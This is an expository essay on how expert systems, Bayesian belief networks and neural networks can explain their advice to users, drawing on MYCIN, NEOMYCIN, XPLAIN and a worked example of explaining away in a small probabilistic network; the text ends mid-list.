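# Explaining neural networks and belief networks to their users

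## What are belief networks, neural networks and models of expertise?

An expert system is a computer program that uses knowledge encoded by its builders to give advice in a specialised field, such as medicine or mineral exploration. The first ones appeared in the 1970s, and most stored their knowledge as if-then rules obtained from human specialists. Belief networks and neural networks can also give this kind of advice. A belief network calculates probabilities, while a neural network applies numerical weights learned from past cases. The large language models behind today's chatbots are also neural networks. Both kinds of network can give good advice through calculations that look little like human reasoning. This is awkward for a doctor, engineer or farmer who has to decide whether to act on the advice and wants to know where it came from.

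### Three programs for one patient

*A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (Derks and de Waal, 2021) uses the example of a patient who comes to a doctor short of breath and worried about lung cancer. The doctor knows that bronchitis and tuberculosis can also cause breathlessness. She knows that smoking makes lung cancer and bronchitis more likely, that a recent trip to Asia makes tuberculosis more likely, and that tuberculosis and lung cancer both give an abnormal chest X-ray. Suppose she can use three programs to help her.

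A rule-based program might have a rule that if the patient is short of breath and the X-ray is abnormal, then there is some evidence of tuberculosis or lung cancer. Another rule uses that conclusion as a condition: if there is evidence of tuberculosis or lung cancer, and the patient has recently been to Asia, then favour tuberculosis. The program chains the rules together, either forwards from the findings or backwards from a possible diagnosis. Few medical rules hold without exception, so builders attached numbers to them. MYCIN, a Stanford program for bacterial infections, used a "certainty factor" between −1 and 1. A trace is a record of the steps a program took to reach a conclusion, which for a rule-based program is the list of rules it applied.

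A belief network, which many authors call a Bayesian network, is a directed graph without cycles. Its nodes are uncertain variables, and each node carries a table of probabilities conditional on its parents, the nodes with arrows pointing into it. The tables together fix the probability of every possible combination of values:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × P(x₂ | parents of x₂) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

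Here x₁ to xₙ are particular values of the n variables, P means "the probability of", and the upright bar means "given". A variable with no parents contributes its prior probability, which is its probability before anyone has observed anything. For the breathless patient the formula becomes

P(a, s, t, c, b, e, x, d) = P(a) P(s) P(t | a) P(c | s) P(b | s) P(e | t, c) P(x | e) P(d | e, b)

where a stands for a visit to Asia, s for smoking, t for tuberculosis, c for lung cancer, b for bronchitis, e for "either tuberculosis or lung cancer", x for the X-ray result and d for breathlessness. Eight yes-or-no variables have 256 combinations, so a plain table of all of them would need 255 separate numbers. The factors on the right need at most 18. The saving comes from the arrows that are missing: there is none from smoking to the X-ray, for example, because smoking affects the X-ray only by way of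 cancer.

When the doctor enters a finding, the program revises the other probabilities by Bayes' theorem:

P(h | f) = P(f | h) × P(h) / P(f)

with h for a hypothesis and f for the finding. Take some invented numbers. One patient in ten has bronchitis, 80% of patients with bronchitis are short of breath, and so are 20% of those without it. Then P(f) is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, and the probability of bronchitis in a breathless patient is 0.08 / 0.26, or about 31%. A full network requires the same kind of sum over every variable that nobody has observed. Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (1991), note that doing this by brute force becomes infeasible beyond a dozen or so variables. Practical algorithms therefore use the missing arrows to break the calculation into smaller pieces.

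The two designs also differ in the direction in which they store knowledge. Diagnostic rules usually run from evidence to disease, and Henrion and his co-authors point out that it is hard to run them backwards to predict the symptoms of a given disease. A belief network can store the probability that bronchitis causes breathlessness, which experts often find easier to judge, and then use Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that a breathless patient has bronchitis.

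A neural network consists of simple units joined by weights. One unit computes

y = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

In this formula, x₁ to xₙ are the unit's inputs, w₁ to wₙ are their weights, b is a constant called the bias, g is a fixed nonlinear function that maps the total into a useful range, and y is the output. A common choice for g is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any total z into a value between 0 and 1. For example, if "smoker" and "short of breath" are coded as 1 and "abnormal X-ray" as 0, with weights of 0.8, 1.1 and 2.0 and a bias of −2, the total is −0.1 and the output is about 0.48. The outputs of some units become the inputs of others, and a unit that is neither an input nor an output of the whole network is called a hidden unit. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights, adjusting them in small steps until the outputs are close to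 the right answers for a large set of past cases.

### What a model of expertise contains

A model of expertise is a system's representation of the concepts, steps and strategies that a human expert uses on a problem. A system can have one of these without the others.

The doctor's concepts are the categories she thinks in, such as bronchitis, smoker and abnormal X-ray, and the relations she sees between them, especially causal ones. Her steps are the inferences she makes on the way to a diagnosis. For example, she considers bronchitis and cancer because the patient smokes, then thinks cancer less likely because the X-ray is clear. Her strategy determines the order of her steps. She may check for the dangerous disease first, or ask the question that best separates two possible diagnoses.

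The builders of early rule-based systems did not see them as full models of expertise. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a chapter about MYCIN, Scott, Clancey and colleagues wrote that a rule-based adviser "need not be a psychological model". Slatter reviewed the better-known systems in *Cognitive emulation in expert system design* and judged that MYCIN and several others had been built with little or no explicit aim of modelling how experts think. One of his few exceptions was INTERNIST, which modelled the clinical reasoning of a diagnostician in internal medicine. He allowed that some resemblance to expert thinking is hard to avoid, since the knowledge comes from experts.

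Strategy was the part most often missing. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey found that MYCIN's rules depended on structural and strategic knowledge that was not written in them. The builders had put a rule's conditions in a certain order for a reason, and the order affected the diagnosis, but they had not recorded the reason in the program. Clancey's remedy was to write the strategy down. NEOMYCIN, a later medical program that Clancey (1986) described, keeps its diagnostic procedure in a separate, structured language, and a student can use it to learn how to form hypotheses, group competing diseases and discriminate among them.

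A belief network usually contains the expert's concepts but not her reasoning steps or her strategy. In the network for the breathless patient, the nodes have names a doctor would use, and the arrows follow causes she would recognise. People choose to build networks this way, though the mathematics does not require it. *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* (Lacave and Díez, 2002) points out that a link by itself means only probabilistic dependence, and becomes causal only when the network models a real mechanism. The network computes its answer by multiplying eight factors and summing over the unobserved variables, which no doctor does.

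A probabilistic system can be given a strategy, which need not be the expert's. Henrion and his co-authors describe a study of fault-finding in motorcycle engines. The decision-theoretic strategy was to test next the untested component with the lowest ratio of test cost to probability of failure. In a simulation that used mechanics' estimates of costs and probabilities, this strategy did about 20% better on expected cost than the test sequences the same mechanics proposed.

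A neural network does not need to have any of the three. Its inputs and outputs may have medical labels, because somebody had to code the cases, but training can produce any weights that give the right answers. A hidden unit may happen to respond to something a doctor would recognise, or to a mixture of things that doctors have no word for.

### What there is to explain, and to whom

"Explain the system" can mean at least four things, and the doctor's question will usually be about only one of them.

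| What needs explaining | A question the doctor might ask | What an answer would contain |
|---|---|---|
| The stored knowledge | How does the program connect smoking with bronchitis? | Rules, links, probabilities or weights, as they stand before any patient arrives |
| The reasoning in this case | Why did lung cancer become more likely when I entered the X-ray? | The findings that moved the result, and the route by which they did so |
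| The evidence | What would best account for this man's breathlessness? | A set of values for the unobserved variables, such as "smoker, with bronchitis" |
| The recommended decision | Should I treat him now, or order another test? | The options compared, and any missing facts that could change the choice |

Lacave and Díez distinguish explanations of stored knowledge, of reasoning and of evidence. An explanation of reasoning accounts for the result, but a user may also want to know why the program failed to reach a conclusion she expected, or what it would have concluded had one finding been different. Explaining the evidence differs from the other two because the answer concerns the patient, not the program's workings. A network can produce the most probable combination of hidden causes without showing why it is more probable than the others.

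Derks and de Waal add decisions, a word they use narrowly for methods that show whether the user is ready to decide and, if she is not, what else she should find out. Probabilities alone cannot explain why one action is better than another, because that also depends on how good or bad each outcome would be. A quantitative decision model combines the probabilities of outcomes with numbers for their value and ranks the actions accordingly. Henrion and colleagues report that practising decision analysts learned early on that the numbers and the recommendation mattered less to their clients than understanding the reasons for the recommendation and the assumptions it depended on.

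The audience matters as much as the question. A developer looking for mistakes needs to see the steps even when the answer is right, because a wrong argument can reach a right answer by accident. When the answer is wrong, she needs to find the faulty piece of knowledge that caused it. Lacave and Díez mention that the builders of HEPAR-II, a medical belief network, debugged it with the explanation facility of the Elvira software package. A full and faithful listing of the steps suits this work, even if it is tedious to read. A doctor with a patient waiting mostly wants to know whether to rely on this particular result. How much she understands depends on her knowledge of the field and her knowledge of the reasoning method, which Lacave and Díez rightly distinguish. She may know a great deal about lungs but not know what a likelihood ratio is (how many times more probable a finding is with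 the disease than without it). Lacave and Díez found no explanation method for belief networks that adjusted to what its user knew, not even one that distinguished novices from experienced users.

### The claim under test

A method is normative if probability theory or decision theory justifies it, whether or not people reason that way. Heuristic methods instead try to imitate a human expert. Lacave and Díez write that inference is harder to explain in normative systems than in heuristic ones. They add that explanation is also more necessary in normative systems, because "normative reasoning methods are more foreign to human beings than heuristic methods".

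Henrion and his co-authors had already listed critics, going back to the 1970s, who saw a mismatch between formal probability and the informal, qualitative way people reason, and who blamed it for results that users could neither understand nor trust. But they thought formal methods were useful partly because they differ from human reasoning. One simple Bayesian program averaged over 90% correct diagnoses of acute abdominal pain, while expert physicians averaged between 65% and 80%. In another project, researchers built two advisers on diseased apple trees, one from rules and one from decision analysis. They tuned the rule-based adviser until it agreed with the expert. When the decision model rated a fungicide treatment as barely worthwhile, against the expert's intuition, the analyst went through the discrepancy with him, and the expert changed his mind. A program that only reproduced his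 reasoning could not have led him to do that. Explanation matters more when a model departs from the expert's reasoning, because without it he would have had no good reason to change his mind.

Lacave and Díez infer this claim only from the nature of the two methods. They do not cite an experiment in which people received explanations from both kinds of system and understood one better. They also concede that neither approach had explanation methods that satisfied end users, so imitating an expert was evidently not enough.

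The contrast between foreign and familiar is also blurred. Henrion and his co-authors found almost no evidence that certainty factors and similar schemes describe human thinking better than probability does. Slatter compared twelve typical features of expert systems with psychological research and concluded that many were implausible as models of expert thought. Experts move flexibly between working forwards from the data and backwards from a hypothesis, whereas a typical system works in one direction. Experts often cannot put their knowledge into words. When asked to explain their reasoning, they may appeal to causes and principles or make up a justification afterwards. If so, a faithful copy of an expert's thinking would not automatically come with an explanation either.

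Some of the knowledge in a belief network is familiar to users. Lacave and Díez themselves say that users understand causal models more easily because people tend to interpret events as causes and effects. The doctor can look at the graph for her breathless patient and agree or disagree with each arrow. She starts to have difficulty when the program combines the arrows into a number, so for belief networks the claim is best read as applying to the reasoning rather than the stored knowledge.

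Neural networks need a separate argument, since Lacave and Díez were not writing about them. A trained set of weights is also foreign to people, but it lacks the justification that a belief network has. A doctor who doubts the belief network's figure of 31% can check it against Bayes' theorem and dispute the numbers that went into it. She can check the arithmetic behind the neural unit's 0.48, but she can't use probability theory to show that 0.8 was the right weight for smoking.

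## Did systems modelled on experts explain themselves well?

If Lacave and Díez are right that heuristic systems are easier to explain, the programs built from experts' rules in the 1970s and 1980s should have given good explanations of their reasoning. MYCIN is the natural test case because its builders described its explanation facility in detail, and members of the same group later published a frank account of its faults.

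### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

The facility began as a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter by members of the MYCIN project, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed, in the programming language LISP, the rule that had led the program to ask its current question. The group realised that translating the rule into English would give a doctor part of the reason for the question, and Randall Davis later expanded the command into two, WHY and HOW.

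Suppose MYCIN is trying to identify a bacterium that has grown from a patient's blood. It looks up the rules that draw conclusions about an organism's identity and tries them in turn. Rule 3 requires the organism's category, so finding the category becomes a new goal, and the program moves on to the rules about categories. One of these is Rule 37, which in plain words runs:

> If the organism is Gram-negative (as shown by a staining test), rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen, and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, then there is strong evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria common in the gut.

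The first three conditions already hold. MYCIN has no rule that could settle the fourth, so it asks the doctor whether the patient caught the infection in hospital.

She can type WHY instead of answering. MYCIN prints its current goal, which is to determine the organism's category, and then Rule 37, listing the conditions it has established separately from the one it has not. A second WHY takes her one step up the chain, to Rule 3 and the goal of identifying the organism. She can move down the chain by typing HOW. If she asks how MYCIN established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, it prints Rule 27, which gave that conclusion a certainty factor of 0.8 and gave 0.2 to the alternative that the organism grows only without oxygen. If she asks about the Gram stain, MYCIN replies that she supplied it in answer to question 11.

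To make this possible, Scott and colleagues had the program keep a "history tree" during the consultation. Each node represents a goal and records whether MYCIN asked the user or tried rules, which rules succeeded, and why the others failed. All the rules use the same 60 or so building blocks, so the builders could write one English template per block instead of an explanation for every rule. MYCIN also uses the tree to answer questions about conclusions it did not reach. When a user asks why it ruled out streptococcus, MYCIN finds the one rule that could have concluded streptococcus and prints the condition that failed. The rule required a round organism, and this one was a rod.

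These answers have high fidelity, meaning they closely match what the system computed, because MYCIN prints the same rules that it applied. However, the calculation of drug doses was partly too mathematical to fit into rules, so the programmers wrote special functions for it. They then had to adapt the code so that these numerical methods could produce explanations too.

### What physicians asked for

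The MYCIN group at Stanford was impressed by a 1973 essay in which Gorry looked back on an MIT program that used decision analysis to advise on acute kidney failure. The program made good decisions, but Gorry concluded that decision analysis could not be the sole basis of such an adviser, and he listed explanation among the chief problems for a successor built with AI methods. The need for explanation seemed "immediately intuitive" to the Stanford group, which did not start from evidence that doctors wanted it.

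Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, later tested the intuition by surveying 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had signed up for a Stanford tutorial on medical computing. The other 61, out of 149 approached (41%), were Stanford faculty or affiliated local doctors who had not signed up. The physicians rated 15 statements about what a consultation program should be able to do, on a scale from −2 to +2.

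The doctors rated the ability to explain diagnostic and treatment decisions highest, with an average of 1.42. Being portable and available at any time came second, at 1.14. Simulating physicians' thought processes came seventh, at 0.64. Never making an incorrect diagnosis came second to last, at −0.45, so these doctors would accept a program that sometimes made mistakes more readily than one that didn't explain its decisions.

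The doctors cared a good deal more about getting an explanation, which ranked first, than about whether the program thought as they did, which ranked seventh. Teach and Shortliffe still concluded that physicians seem to prefer a system that functions as much like a human consultant as possible. The ratings support this conclusion for a consultant's manner, but only mildly for a consultant's reasoning.

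The survey recorded what the doctors wanted, but nobody showed them an explanation and asked whether it helped, and 46% of them had no experience of computing. Teach and Shortliffe warn in a footnote that they cannot generalise with certainty to physicians nationally, but their recommendations say there is no reason to expect a national survey to differ markedly. It is safer to rely on the footnote, because nearly everyone they surveyed worked in or alongside a university.

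### What the rules did not contain

The weaknesses became clear when a program called GUIDON used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his *Epistemology* article, Clancey (1983) describes his surprise at how little the explanation facility could help a student. One of his examples is Rule 543. It applies if the infection is meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial and the patient is taking corticosteroids. The rule then gives evidence for three organisms: *E. coli* (at 0.4), *Klebsiella* and *Pseudomonas*. A student could reasonably ask several questions about this rule.

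| Question | What the answer requires | What MYCIN had stored |
|---|---|---|
| Why do steroids point to these bacteria? | Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection | Only the link from steroids to the three names |
| Why these three together? | All are Gram-negative rods, which are an unusual cause of bacterial meningitis | No such grouping, nor even the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium |
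| Why establish meningitis before asking whether it is bacterial? | The program works from general diagnoses down to specific ones | The order of the conditions, without the reason |
| Why ask about alcoholism before steroids? | There is no medical reason | The rule numbers: the alcoholism rule is number 535 |

Clancey calls the missing items support, structural and strategic knowledge. The last row is the oddest because MYCIN tries the rules for a goal in numerical order, which is the order in which the builders entered them. The true answer to a sensible question about strategy can therefore be that the builders happened to enter one rule before another. A student cannot ask MYCIN such questions anyway, since the program treats WHY as a request for the rule that needs the fact and the goal which that rule serves.

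The numbers are not much clearer. Clancey notes that certainty factors in MYCIN's causal rules generally mix how probable something is with how important it is to consider it when choosing treatment. A user who keeps asking HOW eventually reaches a figure such as 0.4 and cannot tell how much of it is probability. A conditional probability in a belief network has a single meaning, though its value may be wrong.

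The medical reasons behind the rules were missing partly because the builders did not write them down, and partly because the experts did not have them all in mind. MYCIN had a rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but a doctor can follow the rule without thinking about this. When the researchers asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not, or did so slowly and tentatively. The justification still matters, because a doctor who knows it can see when to break the rule, such as when the infection might kill the child and damage to the teeth is a lesser concern.

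A justification also has no natural stopping point. Clancey points out that explaining the tetracycline rule soon leads to the chemistry of bonding, but that people are satisfied much earlier, once the explanation reaches something they already understand, such as discoloured teeth. The explanation that satisfies them may be inaccurate. For example, teachers have long told medical students that bacteria eat glucose, to help them remember to suspect bacterial meningitis when the spinal fluid is low in glucose. Biologists have discredited this account, but it remains a useful mnemonic.

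Clancey describes a small program that supplied causes for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules on bacterial meningitis. It restated each rule as part of a standard story in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and produces symptoms. For a rule that links alcoholism to one kind of meningitis, it printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible to infection.

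He considered making MYCIN reason through these steps, but doctors often cannot observe how an organism got in and have to work it out from the diagnosis. He concluded that the causal knowledge had to be stored in addition to the diagnostic rules and would overlap with them, so the better explanation came from knowledge that the program did not use to reach its answer.

A trace can also be too long. Lacave and Díez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, found it very difficult to get a coherent argument from MYCIN when it had chained many rules. A user could add a number to WHY to get a summary of several rules, but Wallis and Shortliffe (1982), in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, report that people seldom used the option. Wick and his colleagues made a more radical proposal, reconstructive explanation, in which a program builds its account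 of a conclusion separately from the steps that produced it.

### Recording the strategy and the reasons

Davis had already tried to give MYCIN some strategy by adding meta-rules, which are rules about the order in which to try other rules. One meta-rule, for pelvic abscesses, put rules that mention Enterobacteriaceae ahead of rules that mention Gram-positive rods. The order is sensible, but the meta-rule again omits the principle behind it, that a doctor should consider common causes first.

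Clancey and his colleagues wrote NEOMYCIN's strategy without mentioning any disease, and kept the medical knowledge in a separate classification of diseases. One meta-rule directs the program to pursue the unusual causes of its current hypothesis, if there are any, and it comes after the meta-rule for common causes. If the hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, the program looks up "unusual causes" in the classification and finds Gram-negative rods, Enterobacteriaceae and *Listeria*.

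This gives NEOMYCIN the information for an answer that MYCIN could not give. If a doctor wants to know why she is being asked about steroids, MYCIN can show her Rule 543. A program organised like NEOMYCIN can tell her that it has considered the common causes of bacterial meningitis and is now checking the unusual ones, which tend to affect patients with weakened defences. NEOMYCIN also asks its questions in a more natural order. It asks whether anything has weakened the patient's defences before it asks about a low white-cell count because, Clancey writes, physicians ask the more general question first.

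To make this improvement, Clancey's team spent many hours with the people who had written MYCIN's rules, working out what each condition was for. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* reports that the new meta-rules were so general that translating them directly into English did not produce a useful explanation, so Diane Warner Hasling had to work with Clancey on a separate explanation facility for NEOMYCIN. Some of the strategy still stayed hidden, because the preference for comparing a diagnosis with its alternatives before moving to its subtypes existed only in the order of the meta-rules. Clancey argues for the new design by analysing what the rules contain, and his chapter includes no trial showing that students learned more from NEOMYCIN's explanations than from MYCIN's.

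Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, sought to capture the reasons for an adviser's steps while the adviser was being built. A programmer who writes an adviser by hand usually knows why each step is there, but the finished code contains only the step. XPLAIN instead uses an automatic programmer, which starts with an abstract goal and breaks it into more specific ones until it reaches operations that a computer can carry out. It uses a domain model, which holds facts about the field, including what causes what, and domain principles, which prescribe what to do given those facts. The system keeps the whole tree of refinements. In Lacave and Díez's description, each node refines the goal above it, and the leaves are the program's basic operations.

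Swartout used the method to rebuild large parts of the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that advises on doses of a heart drug. If such a program lowers the dose because the patient's blood calcium is high, a trace can show the calcium test and the reduction that followed. A user can follow the tree up from the reduction to its goal, which is to avoid poisoning the patient. The domain model can supply the cause, which is that high calcium and digitalis make the heart prone to the same rhythm disturbances. Swartout rated the new explanations better than the old ones, but he was judging his own system.

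XPLAIN's tree records how the automatic programmer designed the adviser, and need not resemble what a cardiologist thinks about at the bedside. So the reasons in it are an expert's reasons, but they justify the method, which could be arithmetic that no expert would do in her head.

A system that stores causes must also choose which ones to include in an explanation. Wallis and Shortliffe gave each concept in a causal chain a complexity score and let users rate their own expertise. Their example explains how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones. A user who rates herself at 3 reads that the gland raises calcium in the blood, which causes the stones. If she asks for more detail, the program widens the complexity range from 3–5 to 3–7 and adds two steps: bone breaks down, which raises the calcium in the blood, and more calcium then passes into the urine. A second score, for importance,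 can make the program include a step that falls outside the complexity range. The technique does not depend on rules, because the links in this chain are causes and effects, like the arrows in the breathless patient's network.

### Do experts reason with rules at all?

The argument so far rests on the assumption that rules are closer than probability to the way an expert thinks. Henrion and Druzdzel (1990) doubted this, as did Henrion, Breese and Horvitz (1991). If they are right, MYCIN did not start with an advantage over a belief network.

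In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus deny that expertise consists of rules. They argue that beginners follow rules, while experts recognise a situation from long experience and respond to it directly. An expert who has to state her rules for a programmer goes back to the ones she learned as a beginner and no longer uses. A program built from those rules would then explain itself as a beginner might.

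In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) found that people often misreport the causes of their judgements. In one experiment, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. None of them gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. If experts are no better at this, the rules they give in interviews may be plausible stories about how they decide, even if their thinking does follow rules.

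Defenders of rules could reply by citing research on people thinking aloud. In *Human Problem Solving* (1972), Newell and Simon had written sets of if-then rules that reproduced much of what people did and said as they thought aloud over puzzles. Ericsson and Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that such commentaries are more reliable than the reasons people give afterwards, which Nisbett and Wilson had mainly criticised. This work supports rules that come from watching experts at work more than rules that come from interviews.

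Clancey defends MYCIN more narrowly. He concedes that the conditions controlling the order of questions do not capture an expert's path, but he maintains that the basic link from finding to hypothesis is "a psychologically valid association". An experienced doctor does go straight from steroids to *E. coli*, and she may be unable to say why because she does not need to think about the intermediate steps or never learned them. Clancey thus accepts the Dreyfuses' point that experts do not deliberate over each step, but still treats the rule as a description of how they get from finding to hypothesis.

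Clancey later became more cautious. He had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". More than a decade later, he saw that a better label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know."

Wallis and Shortliffe thought that a program's approach need not be identical to an expert's, provided that users can understand its steps and find them logical. MYCIN's trace alone met that standard for individual steps. It showed which facts the program had used and where an alternative had failed, but it did not explain the order of the questions or the medical grounds for a rule.

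Those two omissions need different fixes. Medical grounds can be added to a program that never reasons with them, as Clancey's story of infection was, and a builder could also add them to a program that calculates probabilities. Strategy is harder to add without changing how the program reasons. An explanation that the program is checking unusual causes because it has finished with the common ones is true only if the program works in that order, so Clancey and his colleagues had to change its reasoning before it could explain its strategy truthfully.

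## Why is a correct probability hard to explain?

When MYCIN printed the rule it was using, a doctor could follow the rule even if she could not see the medical reason behind it. A program that uses a belief network can print its steps too, but they are multiplications and additions, and a doctor who checks every one may still not know why the program reached its answer. Henrion and Druzdzel (1990), in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, give an example small enough to work through by hand, which they used both to study how people reason and to try out explanations.

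### Harry's sneeze

Harry is visiting a new acquaintance when he starts to sneeze. He may be getting a cold, or he may be allergic to a cat in the house. Then he notices small paw marks on the furniture. Finally, he hears a small dog barking in the next room. After each discovery, how likely is it that he is getting a cold?

The network has seven yes-or-no variables. Its arrows run from cat to allergy, from cold and allergy to sneezing, from cat and dog to paw marks, and from dog to barking. Before Harry notices anything, a cold has probability 0.08, and a cat and a dog each have probability 0.1. A cat causes an allergy attack with probability 0.8, and nothing else causes one. A dog causes barking with probability 0.5, and nothing else does.

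Sneezing and paw marks have two possible causes each, so the network needs a way to combine them. Henrion and Druzdzel use the noisy-OR rule. It gives each cause that is present an independent chance of producing the effect, so the effect fails to appear only if every cause fails:

P(effect | causes present) = 1 − (1 − l) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the strengths of the causes that are present, and l is the "leak", the probability that the effect occurs when no cause is present. The rule is "noisy" because a cause can be present without producing the effect, whereas in an ordinary logical OR any one cause is enough. The rule also saves the builders work, since an effect with ten possible causes needs 11 numbers instead of the 1,024 in a full table.

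Cold and allergy each cause sneezing with probability 0.9, and there is no leak. If Harry has both, he sneezes with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. Cat and dog each cause paw marks with probability 0.5, with a leak of 0.1. With one animal, the probability of paw marks is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, which is more than 0.5 because the marks might have another source. With both animals, it is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.775.

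To follow the calculation, imagine 100,000 visits like this one and, at each stage, keep only those that match what Harry has observed so far.

| | All visits | He sneezes | He also sees paw marks | He also hears barking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold and cat | 800 | 778 | 445 | 30 |
| Cold, no cat | 7,200 | 6,480 | 940 | 178 |
| Cat, no cold | 9,200 | 6,624 | 3,792 | 257 |
| Neither | 82,800 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
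| **Share with a cold** | **8%** | **52%** | **27%** | **45%** |

Of the 100,000 visits, 100,000 × 0.1 × 0.92 = 9,200 involve a cat and no cold. The cat sets off an allergy in 80% of these, and the allergy makes Harry sneeze in 90% of those, which leaves 6,624. Harry does not yet know whether there is a dog, so the chance of paw marks is a weighted average of the chances without and with a dog, 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.775 = 0.5725, which leaves 3,792 visits. For him to hear barking as well, there must be a dog (0.1), the two animals must have left marks (0.775) and the dog must bark (0.5). Multiplying 6,624 by these three probabilities gives 257 visits.

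The probability of a cold is the share of remaining visits with a cold. After the sneeze this is 7,258 / 13,882, or 0.52. It falls to 1,385 / 5,177, or 0.27, after the paw marks and rises to 208 / 465, or 0.45, after the barking. Henrion and Druzdzel print 0.52 for the sneeze and 0.44 for the barking. They print no figure for the paw marks, but 0.27 follows from their numbers.

### Why does a barking dog make a cold more likely?

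The dog makes it more likely that Harry has a cold, even though dogs don't cause colds. The dog could have made the paw marks, so they are weaker evidence of a cat. If a cat is less likely, so is an allergy, and a cold is the only other explanation for Harry's sneezing.

The program's calculation contains nothing like this argument. It adds up products such as

0.08 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.00178

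which is the probability that Harry has a cold, there is no cat, he sneezes, there is a dog, there are paw marks and the dog barks. Harry cannot observe the cold, the cat, the allergy or the dog directly, so there are 16 such products, of which all but four are zero. The program adds the ones that include a cold and divides by the total. A trace that listed all 16 would have perfect fidelity, but no line in it would connect the dog with the paw marks.

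A patient reader could work out the connection from the table, but only if she already suspected that it involved the paw marks. Barking is heard on 19% of the visits with a cold and no cat, but only 7% of the visits with a cat. This is because 38% of the catless houses with paw marks have a dog, compared with 14% of the houses with both a cat and paw marks.

This is an example of explaining away, in which belief in one cause of an observed effect falls when another cause becomes more likely. In Harry's case, the dog and the cat are alternative explanations for the paw marks, and the allergy and the cold are alternative explanations for the sneezing. Explaining away happens only after Harry observes the effect. Before he sneezes, news of a cat should not change his belief that he has a cold.

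Henrion and Druzdzel worked out exactly when this happens. Suppose a and b are independent possible causes of an effect c. Once someone has observed c, evidence for a lowers belief in b if

P(c | a and b) × P(c | neither) < P(c | a only) × P(c | b only)

For sneezing, the left side is 0.99 × 0 = 0 and the right side is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For paw marks, the two sides are 0.0775 and 0.3025. Effects that follow the noisy-OR rule always meet the condition, as long as the causes can fail.

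If the left side is larger, evidence for one cause makes the other more likely instead. Henrion and Druzdzel's example is smoke from a fire that needs both flammable material and a source of ignition. Someone who sees smoke and then finds flammable material should become more confident that there was a source of ignition. In the diagram, this case looks the same as Harry's, with two causes leading to one effect. A user can't tell from the arrows whether evidence for one cause should make her more or less confident in the other, because that depends on the numbers.

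### Where the difficulty comes from

MYCIN's conclusions depended on a limited list of rules that had succeeded. In a belief network, a finding can change the probability of almost any variable connected to it by a path of arrows, whichever way the arrows point. No arrow joins the dog to the cold, but learning about the dog can change the probability of a cold through the paw marks, the cat, the allergy and the sneezing. This happens only if Harry has both sneezed and seen the marks, so a user cannot learn a fixed list of which facts bear on which. Harry's network has only one path between any two variables, but larger networks often have several, and one path may raise a probability while another lowers it.

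Harry often has to reason against the arrows as well. The arrows go from causes to effects, but he sees effects and wants to know their causes. To get from the barking to the cold, he has to reason back from the bark to the dog, across from the dog to the cat, which could also have made the marks, forwards from the cat to the allergy, and across from the allergy to the cold. People find it easier to reason from cause to effect. In *Causal Schemas in Judgments under Uncertainty* (1980), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether a girl is more likely to have blue eyes if her mother has them, or a mother if her daughter has them. The two probabilities are equal if blue eyes are equally common in both generations. Most people who thought the probabilities differed said the first was higher.

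An explanation in words has to put the steps in some order, but the mathematics does not supply one. Suppose Harry hears the dog before he notices the paw marks. The barking then leaves the probability of a cold at 52%, and the marks lower it to 45%. If he sneezes last, the probability stays at 8% after the barking and the marks, and the sneeze raises it to 45%. The final probability is 45% in every order, but "the barking made a cold more likely" is true for only one order of discovery. A program could explain the findings in the order the user entered them, but she might have entered them in any order, or all at once.

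The intermediate quantities that a program calculates can also mislead users. In Judea Pearl's 1986 method for larger networks, each variable receives one set of numbers from its parents (causal support) and another from its children (evidential support). The belief in each value is proportional to the product of the two. Sember and Zukerman (1989), in *Strategies for Generating Micro Explanations for Bayesian Belief Networks*, give an example with three competing hypotheses. New information raises the causal support for one hypothesis from 0.30 to 0.33, yet belief in it falls from 0.45 to 0.43. This happens because the causal support for a rival has risen by more, from 0.38 to 0.46, and the evidence has almost eliminated the third hypothesis, so the first two share nearly all the belief. A user who saw only that support for a hypothesis had gone up would expect belief in it to go up too.

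Such mismatches matter most when the result is already not what the user expected. Suermondt and Cooper, in *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference*, give four reasons why that may happen:

- There are too many findings for her to combine in her head.
- The findings conflict, and their combined effect is different from what she expected.
- She does not understand the chains of reasoning that connect the findings to the result.
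- She disagrees with the network's builders about what follows from the findings.

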